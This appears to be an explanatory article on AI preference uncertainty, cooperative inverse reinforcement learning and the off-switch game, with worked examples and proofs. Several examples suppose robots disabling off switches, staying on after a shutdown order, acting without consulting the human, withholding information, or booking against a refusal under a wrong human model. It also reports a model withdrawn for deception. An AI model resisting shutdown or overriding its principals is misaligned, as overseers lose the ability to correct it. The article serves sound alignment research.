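# Whether uncertainty over objectives escapes the fixed-objective problem

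## Fixed objectives and the proposal to make machines uncertain about them

Preference uncertainty is a proposal for designing artificial intelligence. The machine holds a probability distribution over what people might want, rather than a single known goal, and revises it as it observes what they do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues have developed the idea since the mid-2010s as their answer to the fixed-objective problem, the danger that a capable machine pursues a wrongly specified objective and resists correction.

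### The standard model

An agent, in AI, is anything that perceives and acts; the word covers thermostats and corporations as well as robots. The field equates intelligence with rationality, which means choosing actions that are likely to achieve one's objectives. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces this notion back to Aristotle, for whom people deliberate about means and take the end as given. The seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld brought in probability. Daniel Bernoulli, a century later, measured outcomes by their utility (their worth to the person concerned) where others had counted money. The modern form comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions behaves as though it had a utility function U and chose the action a with the highest expected utility:

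EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and the probability that a leads to an outcome is that outcome's weight.

The formula does not specify U. In what Russell calls the standard model, people specify U fully in advance and the machine optimises it. A route-finding program receives a destination and a cost for each stretch of road. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, receives a reward function that scores what happens to it. Outside AI, control theorists minimise cost functions and statisticians minimise loss functions in much the same way. The standard model has worked very well in chess and in laboratories, where a designer can foresee most of what the machine might do.

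A fixed objective works less well when it leaves out things people care about. Suppose an engineer gives a robot the sole objective of getting a cup of coffee to her desk, worth 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not. The objective contains no term for the colleague whose cup the robot takes, or for the vase in the corridor, so any plan that makes the coffee slightly more certain at their expense scores higher. The engineer may see the damage and press the off switch. If the robot puts the chance of this at 10 per cent, and the coffee is otherwise certain, then leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.9 and disabling it has an expected value of 1. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Russell's line on this point, "you can't fetch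 the coffee if you're dead".

The same arithmetic applies to almost any objective, and it would do little harm if the objective were correct. It causes trouble because people leave things out when they write objectives down, and a capable machine has reason to protect whatever they wrote. Russell thinks that loss of control is close to inevitable if highly capable machines follow the standard model.

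### Three principles

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes replacing the standard model with a design based on three principles. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It does not know at first what those preferences are. Whatever it learns about them ultimately comes from human behaviour.

A "preference" here is a ranking of entire futures, including gambles between futures. "Behaviour" includes choices, commands, requests and inaction, as well as the objects and institutions that people have made. The first principle does not tell the machine to adopt human preferences as its own. A person's behaviour in the morning often shows that she wants coffee, and the robot should then bring her some without wanting to drink it itself.

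Russell has kept to this position. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. InternetUA published Russell's comments on the decision, in Ukrainian, in *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). He said people assume that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what we want, and he called that goal unattainable.

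However, uncertainty alone changes very little. If a machine can learn nothing more about what people want, it may as well replace its distribution over objectives with their average, and it is then optimising one definite objective again. Russell grants this, but says his model differs from the standard one because evidence about preferences flows from people to the machine while it runs. The standard model is the extreme case in which people can state the relevant objective completely and correctly.

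### The assistance game

The mathematical version of the proposal is the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it under the name in their title, which researchers shorten to CIRL. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the older technique of watching an agent and inferring which reward function would explain its behaviour.) The game has two players, a human H and a robot R, and these parts:

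- S, the set of states the world can be in.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that state s′ follows when the players take actions aᴴ and aᴿ in state s.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. Each θ in Θ stands for one complete account of what the human might want.
- r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward function. Both players receive the same reward, and it depends on θ.
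- P₀(s₀, θ), a probability distribution over the starting state and θ. Its part concerning θ is the prior, the machine's initial probabilities over human preferences.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

At the start of the game, s₀ and θ are drawn from P₀. The human and the robot both know this prior, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players observe the state, act, and see each other's action. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards.

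The paper's example is a small office-supply business. The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the human cares about paperclips relative to staples. A batch is worth θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple. The human moves first and can make two items in any mixture. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. With no evidence about θ and a prior that favours neither product, the robot makes the mixed batch, because it is worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 paperclips or 90 staples have an expected value of 45.

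Realistic versions need a much larger Θ. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), θ is the blueprint of a house in the video game Minecraft, which gives more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The prior is a "predefined distribution", and in practice the paper draws blueprints from a dataset of houses. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) relaxes the assumption that θ is fixed. The game repeats over many rounds, and the human's preference may differ from one round to the next. Nature fixes the whole sequence of preferences before play starts, and the assistant sees the reward it has earned after each round. The paper proves that learning to assist well runs into fundamental limits if an adversary can choose the preferences in response to earlier rounds.

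### Prior, human model and posterior

To learn anything from the human's move, the robot needs a rule that states how likely each human action is under each possible θ. This rule is the human model. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior to give the posterior, the robot's probabilities after it has seen action a:

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) × P(θ′)

The sum in the denominator runs over every candidate θ′ and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

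Shrink the office-supply game so that θ has only two possible values, 0.2 (the human mostly wants staples) and 0.8 (she mostly wants paperclips), and let the prior give each a probability of one half. The human makes two staples. Suppose the human model gives that action a probability of 0.54 if θ is 0.2 and 0.16 if θ is 0.8. The posterior probability of 0.2 is then

(0.54 × 0.5) / (0.54 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5) ≈ 0.77.

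The robot's average estimate of θ falls from 0.5 to about 0.34. Ninety staples now have an expected value of about 60, against 50 for the mixed batch, so the robot chooses the staples. One small observation has changed its choice, as Russell intends such evidence to do.

The robot handles further observations the same way, using each posterior as the prior for the next update. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior. The robot can therefore discard the interaction history, the full sequence of what it did and observed, without losing any useful information about θ.

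The human has a reason to teach the robot. If she considered just her own two items, she would make one of each only when she valued the products equally, at θ = 0.5. In the optimal solution of the original game, where θ can take any value between 0 and 1, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. At θ = 0.49, this choice loses her 0.02 on her own turn, but it leads the robot to make a mixed batch worth 50 instead of staples worth 45.9. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not allow for this choice, because it assumes that the human acts as if the robot were not there.

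### The noisily rational human

A machine's model of people has to allow for their mistakes. Russell gives the example of a chess player who loses after making a move that led to a forced loss. A machine that assumed players were perfectly rational might conclude that she wanted to lose.

The usual remedy is Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality, under which people choose better options exponentially more often than worse ones. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it as a common framework for many kinds of human feedback. In a simple form, the probability that a person with preferences θ picks option c is

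P(c | θ) = exp(β × r(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′; θ))

where the sum runs over all the options c′ open to her. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she always takes the best option.

The figures of 0.54 and 0.16 above come from this formula with β = 1. Set β to 3 and the same two staples raise the probability that θ is 0.2 to 0.97. Set it to 0.2 and the probability reaches only 0.56, too little to move the robot off the mixed batch. (Readers who turn to *The Off-Switch Game* should know that β runs the other way there, so that 0 stands for a perfectly rational human.)

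The formula applies to more than deliberate choices. Jeon and colleagues interpret pressing a robot's off switch as a choice between the robot stopping now and finishing what it had begun. A person who presses the switch probably prefers that the robot stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the same interpretation to prove that, under certain conditions, a machine uncertain about human preferences does better to leave its off switch working.

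The Boltzmann formula is used partly for convenience, but it also has principled derivations. Pitis (2026) reviews them in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* and adds his own, which concerns how an artificial agent ought to choose, not how people do. Several of the derivations, including his, assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options must not change when a third is added. This condition is doubtful when options are near-duplicates. Given ten paraphrases of one answer and a single different answer, all equally good, a Boltzmann chooser picks one of the paraphrases about 91 per cent of the time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that accurate inference about human values requires richer models of bounded rationality.

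The value of β is a separate difficulty. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, so observed choices can reveal only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. Pitis notes that no set of axioms determines β either. Designers therefore have to pick a value or estimate one under further assumptions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains chatbots on people's comparisons of answers, the common practice is to hold β fixed as a measure of how noisy the feedback is overall. The value affected performance in the simulated navigation task of the 2016 CIRL paper, where the robot did best when it expected a moderately reliable human. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, too many values of θ predicted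 the same path for the human to tell them apart.

### The objection

Critics answer that such a machine still has a fixed objective. Its designers choose the prior and the human model before it runs, and together these determine the value of every action after every possible interaction history, so they act as a higher-level objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves write that their robot "always has the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human". If the prior or the human model is wrong, a capable machine might pursue the resulting objective as the coffee robot pursued its cup, even disabling its off switch, and the proposal would have moved the fixed-objective problem without solving it.

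## Deference as information gathering in the off-switch game

The best-known theorem in favour of preference uncertainty is the off-switch result of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. It rests on the fact that a robot uncertain about a person's preferences can learn about them from whether she presses the switch. Earlier, in 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues had less success when they tried to add terms to a known utility function so that a machine would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. The best they could get was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off.

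### The game

The off-switch game is an assistance game cut down to a single decision. The robot has an action in mind, and U is the action's value to the human. She knows U but cannot write down her preferences well enough to pass it on, so the robot has only a probability distribution over U. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act: it carries out the action without consulting her, perhaps by disabling the switch. The payoff is U.
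- Wait: it tells her what it proposes to do and leaves the switch working. If she lets it go ahead the payoff is U, and if she switches it off the payoff is 0.
- Switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.

Deference means choosing to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend the game as an abstract model, like the Prisoner's Dilemma. It represents situations that can involve many people and machines, long interactions, and even deception or force.

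Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when its value is U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U], since the robot gets U with probability π(U) and nothing otherwise. On its own, the robot would act if E[U] were positive and switch itself off if E[U] were negative, which is worth max(E[U], 0). Its incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

A robot that maximises expected payoff waits if Δ is positive and decides for itself if Δ is negative.

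The robot gains from waiting only if the human's choice is linked to U. Suppose that lightning, rather than a person, might trip the switch, and that it spares the robot with a fixed probability p. Waiting is then worth p × E[U], which can never exceed max(E[U], 0), so the robot gains nothing by waiting. A person tends to press the switch when the action is bad, so her choice gives the robot information about U.

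### When the human is rational

A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and presses the switch if U is below 0. Waiting therefore yields U in the first case and 0 in the second, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)].

The proof that Δ cannot be negative is short. The quantity max(U, 0) is never smaller than U, so its expectation is at least E[U]. It is also never smaller than 0, so its expectation is at least 0. Hence

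E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0), and so Δ ≥ 0.

If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, the inequality is strict, so waiting is the only best choice.

Russell illustrates this with a hotel booking, and Neth works through the numbers in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). A robot assistant is considering an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If the robot asks first, Alice has a 60 per cent chance of approving, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. If she refuses, the value is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and Δ = 18 − 10 = 8. This gain equals the expected loss that her refusal prevents, since 40 per cent of the time the booking would be worth −20 on average.

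The robot still has a reason to ask when it is fairly sure of the answer, but the reason is weaker. If the range runs from −10 to 90, the robot is 90 per cent confident that Alice wants the hotel. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Δ falls to 0.5. If the range ran from 10 to 110, Δ would be 0, because the robot has a reason to ask only when it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. It would be as uncertain as before about how much Alice would like the hotel, but it would know that she would say yes.

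Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth u. If u is positive, acting is worth u and waiting is worth π(u)u, so Δ = −u(1 − π(u)). If u is negative, the robot can get 0 by switching itself off, while waiting is worth π(u)u, so Δ = π(u)u. Neither expression can be greater than 0. (*The Off-Switch Game* prints the two cases in swapped order.) If the human never errs, Δ is 0 and the robot has no preference, but any chance of a mistake makes Δ negative. The coffee robot was certain in this way, and its Δ was 0.9 − 1 = −0.1.

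### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem on the value of information. The theorem's best-known version comes from a three-page note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) sets out Good's proof and finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 work.

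An agent has to choose one of several acts, and before choosing it can make a free observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. Let u(j) be the utility of act j. Good proved that

Σ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ E[u(j) | Eₖ] ≥ maxⱼ E[u(j)]

The left side is the value of looking first and then choosing the best act given the result, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because an agent that has looked can still do what it would have done without looking, and may find a better act. The two sides are equal only if one act would be best whatever the result.

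In the off-switch game, the observation is the human's answer, from which the robot learns whether U is positive or negative. A robot that heard a rational human's answer and then decided for itself would go ahead when she approved and stop when she refused, so it would get the same payoff as a robot that left the decision to her. Neth notes that deferring still differs from learning in Good's sense, because Good's agent keeps all its options after learning, whereas a robot that defers cannot carry on after a refusal. This difference matters once the human's answers may mislead.

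Good's theorem also has conditions. The agent must maximise expected utility, it must be certain that it will update its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the observation must not change its options or utilities. Neth doubts that real machines will meet these conditions. Designers might want a cautious machine to follow a decision theory that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, but such a machine sometimes prefers not to look because the evidence might be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and a machine that gives even a small probability to updating wrongly can, in some situations, rationally turn down free information. The third condition might fail because asking Alice about the hotel could change what she wants.

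These doubts weaken the claim that uncertainty guarantees deference, though they do not show that uncertain machines would usually refuse to ask. Russell wants such a guarantee when he speaks of provably beneficial machines. Neth adds that a single failure to defer could be serious if the action were irreversible.

### When the human makes mistakes

Perfect human rationality is a strong assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do, and the child pressing the switch would be almost no evidence of whether the car was doing it.

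To make this precise, they let the robot's belief about U be a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and variance σ². For such a distribution, and a smooth function π, a standard identity gives

E[π(U)U] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]

where π′(U) is the rate at which the probability of approval rises as the action gets better. To find Δ, subtract max(μ, 0). If μ is positive, the robot on its own would have acted, and the result is σ²E[π′(U)] minus μ times the probability that the human presses the switch. If μ is negative, the robot on its own would have switched itself off, and the result is σ²E[π′(U)] minus |μ| times the probability that she lets it go ahead. Write C, for correction, when she overrules what the robot would have done alone. Both cases then fit one formula:

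Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

The term |μ| Pr(C) is the robot's expected loss from corrections if they were independent of U. It grows with the robot's confidence that its choice is right and with the chance that the human will overrule it. The other term is the robot's expected gain because her corrections do depend on U. In this term, σ² measures how much the robot has left to learn, and E[π′(U)] measures how closely her decisions follow the value of the action. If on average she became less likely to approve as actions got better, this term would be negative, and the robot would never wait.

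For the noisily rational human of the previous section, with rationality parameter β, the probability of approval is π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)). With μ = 1, σ = 1 and β = 1, the gain is about 0.178 and the loss about 0.303, so Δ is about −0.125 and the robot acts without asking. If σ is 3 instead, Δ rises to about 0.6 and the robot waits for the same human. With a perfectly rational human, the robot would wait even at σ = 1, though Δ would be only 0.08. An unreliable human therefore retains control only while the robot is sufficiently uncertain.

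The Gaussian belief and the Boltzmann human are convenient, but the reasoning does not need them. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, calculate the value of asking for any belief and any pattern of mistakes. It follows from their result that asking beats acting when the harm the human would correctly stop is greater than the benefit she would wrongly stop:

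P(U < 0) × P(she stops it | U < 0) × average harm > P(U > 0) × P(she stops it | U > 0) × average benefit

In the original hotel example, the expected harm is 0.4 × 20 = 8 and the expected benefit is 0.6 × 30 = 18. If Alice is equally likely to answer wrongly whether the action would harm or benefit her, the robot should ask as long as the chance of a wrong answer is below about 31 per cent.

### The price of uncertainty

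Since Δ grows with σ², a designer might try to make a robot safe by making it very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in a version of the game with a designer and an unknown customer. The designer knows how preferences vary across customers, say from market research, and the robot receives a noisy estimate of what this customer wants. The designer can make the robot treat the estimate as noisier than it is, which keeps the robot more uncertain and gives it a stronger incentive to wait.

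A robot that is too uncertain also becomes less useful. The robot produced the most value on average when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. As its uncertainty grew beyond that point, Δ continued to rise but the value fell. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, since permission to proceed is worth little if the robot has proposed the wrong action. A robot with no idea what the customer wants cannot choose a sensible action to propose.

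Extra uncertainty is therefore a poor substitute for an accurate prior. If a designer overstates the robot's uncertainty, the robot defers more but produces less value, and this tradeoff worsens as tasks become more complex. Understating the uncertainty makes the robot hard to correct.

### Repeated rounds and costly questions

So far the robot has made one decision, and there has been no penalty for asking. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes both assumptions. Corrigibility is a machine's readiness to accept shutdown or changes to its goals without resisting or manipulating anyone. In the off-switch game, it means giving the human the chance to press the switch.

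In their example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. It proposes one in the first round, and the human tells it to shut off. In a one-round game the robot would comply, because it has just learned that the action is worse than doing nothing. But here 99 rounds remain, and the other action might be good. Suppose the robot believes, as in the hotel example, that the other action's value lies between −40 and 60. If it stays on, proposes that action and repeats it if the human approves, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 30 × 99 = 1,782. Shutting down is worth 0. The robot therefore stays on despite the order, does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes the other action in the next.

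The problem arises because the human has only two answers, so she cannot reject a proposal without shutting the robot off. Freedman and Gleave add a third answer, "wait", which tells the robot to drop the proposal but stay on. A rational human will then say "shut off" only if no other action is worth taking, so a robot that knows this has nothing to gain by staying on. However, the human now has to judge everything else the robot might propose, as well as the current proposal.

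Longer games also make human mistakes more likely, because a plan that unfolds over many rounds is harder to assess than a single action. A robot with an accurate model of the human will expect more errors and override the human's answers more often. One remedy is to have the robot ask about small, simple steps. A commenter on the post objected that small steps can also be hard to judge, because a person asked to approve individual bits sent over the internet would have little idea of their consequences. The reply accepted the concern and added that nobody has a general method for choosing the right size of step.

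Asking about every step also requires many questions. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that nobody would want to own because it checks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. If each question takes time and attention worth c, the robot should ask only when Δ is greater than c. In the original hotel example, it would ask at any c below 8. In the version where it is 90 per cent confident, it would book without asking if c were above 0.5. So even a robot with the right prior and a perfectly rational owner will sometimes act without giving her the chance to stop it.

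Freedman and Gleave can only partly fix this. Their robot skips some questions but still values the human's feedback and shuts down if she explicitly tells it to. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. Their reason is that when the robots in their examples failed the strict test, they mostly paused or fell back on cautious behaviour, and were unlikely to carry out a plan the human had just rejected. This is somewhat reassuring, but it rests on a few constructed examples, and they leave open how much harm such a robot could do.

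### Private information

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows, and also knows U. But a capable robot may well have information that she lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani, Russell and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side sees only part of the situation. It keeps the other favourable assumptions, which are that the game lasts one round, the robot can consult the human without penalty, and the human is perfectly rational and has the same payoff as the robot.

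Their main example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on one version, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. The payoffs from running the code are:

| Human's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
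| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0 she faces an even chance of +3 or −5, which averages −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, which averages +2, so she approves. Over the four equally likely cases, the expected payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

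The pair can do better if the assistant runs the 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the 2.0 code. When asked, the human refuses on version 1.0, which avoids the crash, and approves on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. The best assistant therefore acts without asking a perfectly rational human half the time, even though she has information that it lacks.

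The original theorem still holds as a special case. Some optimal solution has the assistant always defer if it has no useful information beyond what the human has, and some optimal solution has it never defer if the human has none beyond what the assistant has. Garber and colleagues found that deference can fall as the human learns more. In a variant of the file example, the system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the human can see only the first digit, the assistant does best by always asking, for an expected payoff of 1. When she can see the whole number, it does best to run one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3.

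This happens because a question also works as a message. If the assistant asks about only one type of code, the human learns which type it has when it asks. Knowing whether the code is 1.0 or 1.1, she can stop it in the one case where it would crash her computer, and the pair can safely run it in all the others. They would lose this advantage if the assistant asked every time.

An assistant that can tell the human everything it has seen can always defer without loss, but a limited increase in what it can say may make it defer less. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who infers nothing from being asked. The same reversals occur, and giving her more information can also lower the payoff. An assistant that controlled what she saw could then have a reason to show her less.

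*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) combines private information with a penalty for asking questions. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably topple. The floor operator cannot see this and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hazard. A safe grasp is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so she expects the proposal to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it. Asking her carries a penalty of 100. If she treats the question as routine, the robot would incur the penalty and receive permission anyway, so it goes ahead without asking and the load falls.

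If the operator knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she takes the question as a warning and stops the grasp. The robot does not know her preferences, but asking is then worthwhile if it thinks the chance that she would want to stop is above about 12 per cent (100/840). Tong therefore proposes designing the interface so that operators understand a question as a warning. The example is somewhat more restrictive than the original game, since the robot can only go ahead or ask. A robot that could also decline to act might avoid the accident on its own.

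Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn about the hazard from accidents. The robot can also teach her by asking when it knows she will approve, so that she takes its next question seriously. Asking for this purpose requires a slightly higher chance that she would want to stop, because the loss from asking comes one round before any benefit.

In the file-deletion games, by contrast, an assistant that acts without asking is maximising the payoff it shares with the human. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem, because the payoff function may leave out part of what the human wants, in which case an assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise it may be harming her. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a different approach to the partially observable game and shows that a small set of utilities is enough to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted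 one-step version. It draws on attainable utility preservation, a measure that counts an action as safe only if it leaves a broad set of other objectives essentially unaffected. Deference then comes from objectives that the designers specify in advance and no longer depends on the machine's uncertainty about what people want.

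## The objection that a prior and a human model are themselves a fixed objective

The results on deference take the prior and the human model as given. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work, and critics of preference uncertainty start from there. Set out in steps, their argument has four premises:

1. The designer fixes the prior and the human model before the machine runs.
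2. Together, the prior and the human model fix the value of every interaction history.
3. The machine maximises that valuation.
4. If the valuation departs from what people want, a capable machine will pursue it anyway and resist correction, as it would with any other wrong objective.

If all four hold, preference uncertainty has moved the fixed-objective problem up a level.

### What the designer supplies

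The first premise predates the assistance game. Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposed machines that learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function, provided that people tell them what counts as evidence about it. LessWrong's *Value learning* quotes the scheme, in which the designer provides a pool of possible utility functions and a rule that gives each one a probability for any interaction history.

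*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) shows how many decisions a designer makes in specifying a prior and a human model. Several reward functions usually explain the same behaviour, so Ramachandran and Amir use a prior to choose among them. They suggest a uniform prior if the designer knows nothing, a Gaussian or Laplace prior if most situations probably matter little, and a Beta prior if a few goals probably matter a great deal. For adventure games, they use a prior from the physics of magnets, which links the rewards of neighbouring situations. They model the person with the Boltzmann formula, which includes a number for how much the designer trusts the person to choose well.

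The human model cannot be left out either. Laidlaw and colleagues list this requirement among the difficulties of assistance games, since ordinary training on human feedback does not have it, and they note that the human models in earlier work can differ a lot from real behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) adds that the robot's update depends on the human's entire policy as well as on the action it just saw, so the robot cannot interpret a "yes" without knowing when she would have said "no".

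### The value of a history

The second premise has a short proof. Hold the human's policy fixed, so that the human model gives the probability of everything she might do under each θ. Let h be a complete interaction history, q a policy for the machine, and R(h; θ) the total reward that h brings if her preferences are θ. The machine does not know θ, so it judges a policy by its expected reward:

V(q) = Σ P(θ) × P(h | θ, q) × R(h; θ)

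The sum runs over every θ and every h. By the rules of conditional probability, P(θ) × P(h | θ, q) is equal to P(h | q) × P(θ | h, q). The last factor does not in fact depend on q. The machine never sees θ, so it chooses its actions only on the basis of what it has observed, and the probability of those actions is the same under every θ. That probability therefore cancels out of Bayes' rule and leaves P(θ | h), which gives

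V(q) = Σ P(h | q) × W(h), where W(h) = Σ P(θ | h) × R(h; θ)

So a machine that maximises expected reward under uncertainty about θ behaves exactly like a machine that knows its objective is W. The designer fully determines W by choosing the candidate reward functions, the prior, the human model, and the machine's model of how the rest of the world works. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the same function for any process that uses a history to assign probabilities to reward functions.

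The proof requires the human's policy to be fixed. In the full assistance game, the human may change how she answers once she knows how the robot will respond, so the same answer can mean different things under different robot policies. The designer still has to specify how she adapts, and this makes V a fixed function of the robot's policy again, although a history's value may now depend on the policy that produced it.

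The hotel example from the previous section is small enough that we can write W out in full. The robot thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, and in its human model she answers correctly.

| History | What the robot believes the booking is worth | W |
|---|---|---|
| Booked without asking | −40 to 60 | 10 |
| Asked, Alice said yes, booked | 0 to 60 | 30 |
| Asked, Alice said no, booked anyway | −40 to 0 | −20 |
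| Not booked | (makes no difference) | 0 |

These four numbers give the earlier values of 10 for booking at once and 18 for asking and obeying. Asking and then booking regardless of her answer is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−20) = 10, the same as not asking.

W uses the robot's belief at the end of the history, even to value events near the start. *Reward function learning* explains why with the example of a domestic robot that has not yet been told whether its job is cooking or washing. Cooking the pizzas is worth 1 if the job is cooking, washing the floor is worth 0.5 if the job is washing, and each turn subtracts 0.05. The robot's job becomes cooking if it enters the kitchen and washing if it enters the muddy room. If the robot values the future by its current belief, it starts with even odds and plans to cook and then wash, for an expected value of 0.6. But once it is in the kitchen, its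 job is cooking, so it stops after cooking the pizzas, which is worth only 0.45 by its original estimate. It would therefore have had a reason at the start to prevent itself from changing its plan later. A machine that keeps one valuation of complete histories throughout avoids this conflict.

### Three meanings of "fixed"

W assigns a fixed value to each history, so the same outcome can have different values depending on what Alice said. The hotel is booked in each of the first three rows of the table, but W is 10, 30 or −20. A robot built on the standard model and told that the hotel is worth 10 would put 10 in all three rows, and would book the hotel even after a refusal if it could.

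Part of the disagreement comes from the word "fixed". It can mean that the machine knows the objective. The hotel robot has no fixed objective in that sense, because it does not know what the booking is worth to Alice. "Fixed" can also mean that nothing people do affects how the machine ranks outcomes. The robot's objective is not fixed in that sense either, since one word from Alice moves the booking from best to worst. Russell's contrast with the standard model rests on these two meanings. But "fixed" can also mean that the objective cannot be revised, and W is fixed in that sense, because Alice's answer selects a row of the table but nothing she says to the robot changes the numbers in it.

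Being closed to revision is not damning on its own. One can describe any deterministic program, even a thermostat's, as maximising a fixed function that assigns 1 to each history the program could produce and 0 to all others. The second premise alone would therefore count against every such program. The third premise makes the objection more serious. The robot in an assistance game calculates W, or something close to it, and searches for plans that increase it, possibly including plans about its own off switch and code.

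### When the valuation is wrong

Like any fixed objective, W does no harm if it is correct. If the prior matches how preferences actually vary and the human model matches how people actually behave, then the expected value of W equals the expected value of what people get. Laidlaw and colleagues say an advantage of assistance games is that the assistant's performance depends on the person's true reward rather than on her feedback, which removes the incentive to deceive her. This is correct within the game, but a machine in use has access to the true reward only through its prior and human model, so it maximises W.

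Suppose the designer of the hotel robot distrusts people and gives it a human model in which Alice answers wrongly 40 per cent of the time. In fact she never does. The robot now thinks a refusal is weak evidence, and the table changes:

| History | W if Alice never errs | W if she errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Booked without asking | 10 | 10 |
| Asked, Alice said yes, booked | 30 | about 14.6 |
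| Asked, Alice said no, booked anyway | −20 | 5 |
| Not booked | 0 | 0 |

The robot now rates booking against Alice's refusal above not booking. It calculates that asking and obeying is worth 7.6 and booking regardless is worth 10, so it books regardless, and would disable its off switch if that were the only way. The bookings Alice would have refused are worth −20 to her on average. One wrong number in the human model is enough to remove the robot's deference, even though it is as uncertain about her preferences as before and still aims to satisfy them.

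This example has only one decision, and the error is large. It shows that the fourth premise can hold, but it doesn't show how often it would. A robot with a better model, or one that could also learn how reliable Alice is, might recover.

### When nothing can be learned

If no possible observation bears on θ, the posterior never moves from the prior. P(θ | h) is then equal to P(θ) for every history, and

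W(h) = Σ P(θ) × R(h; θ)

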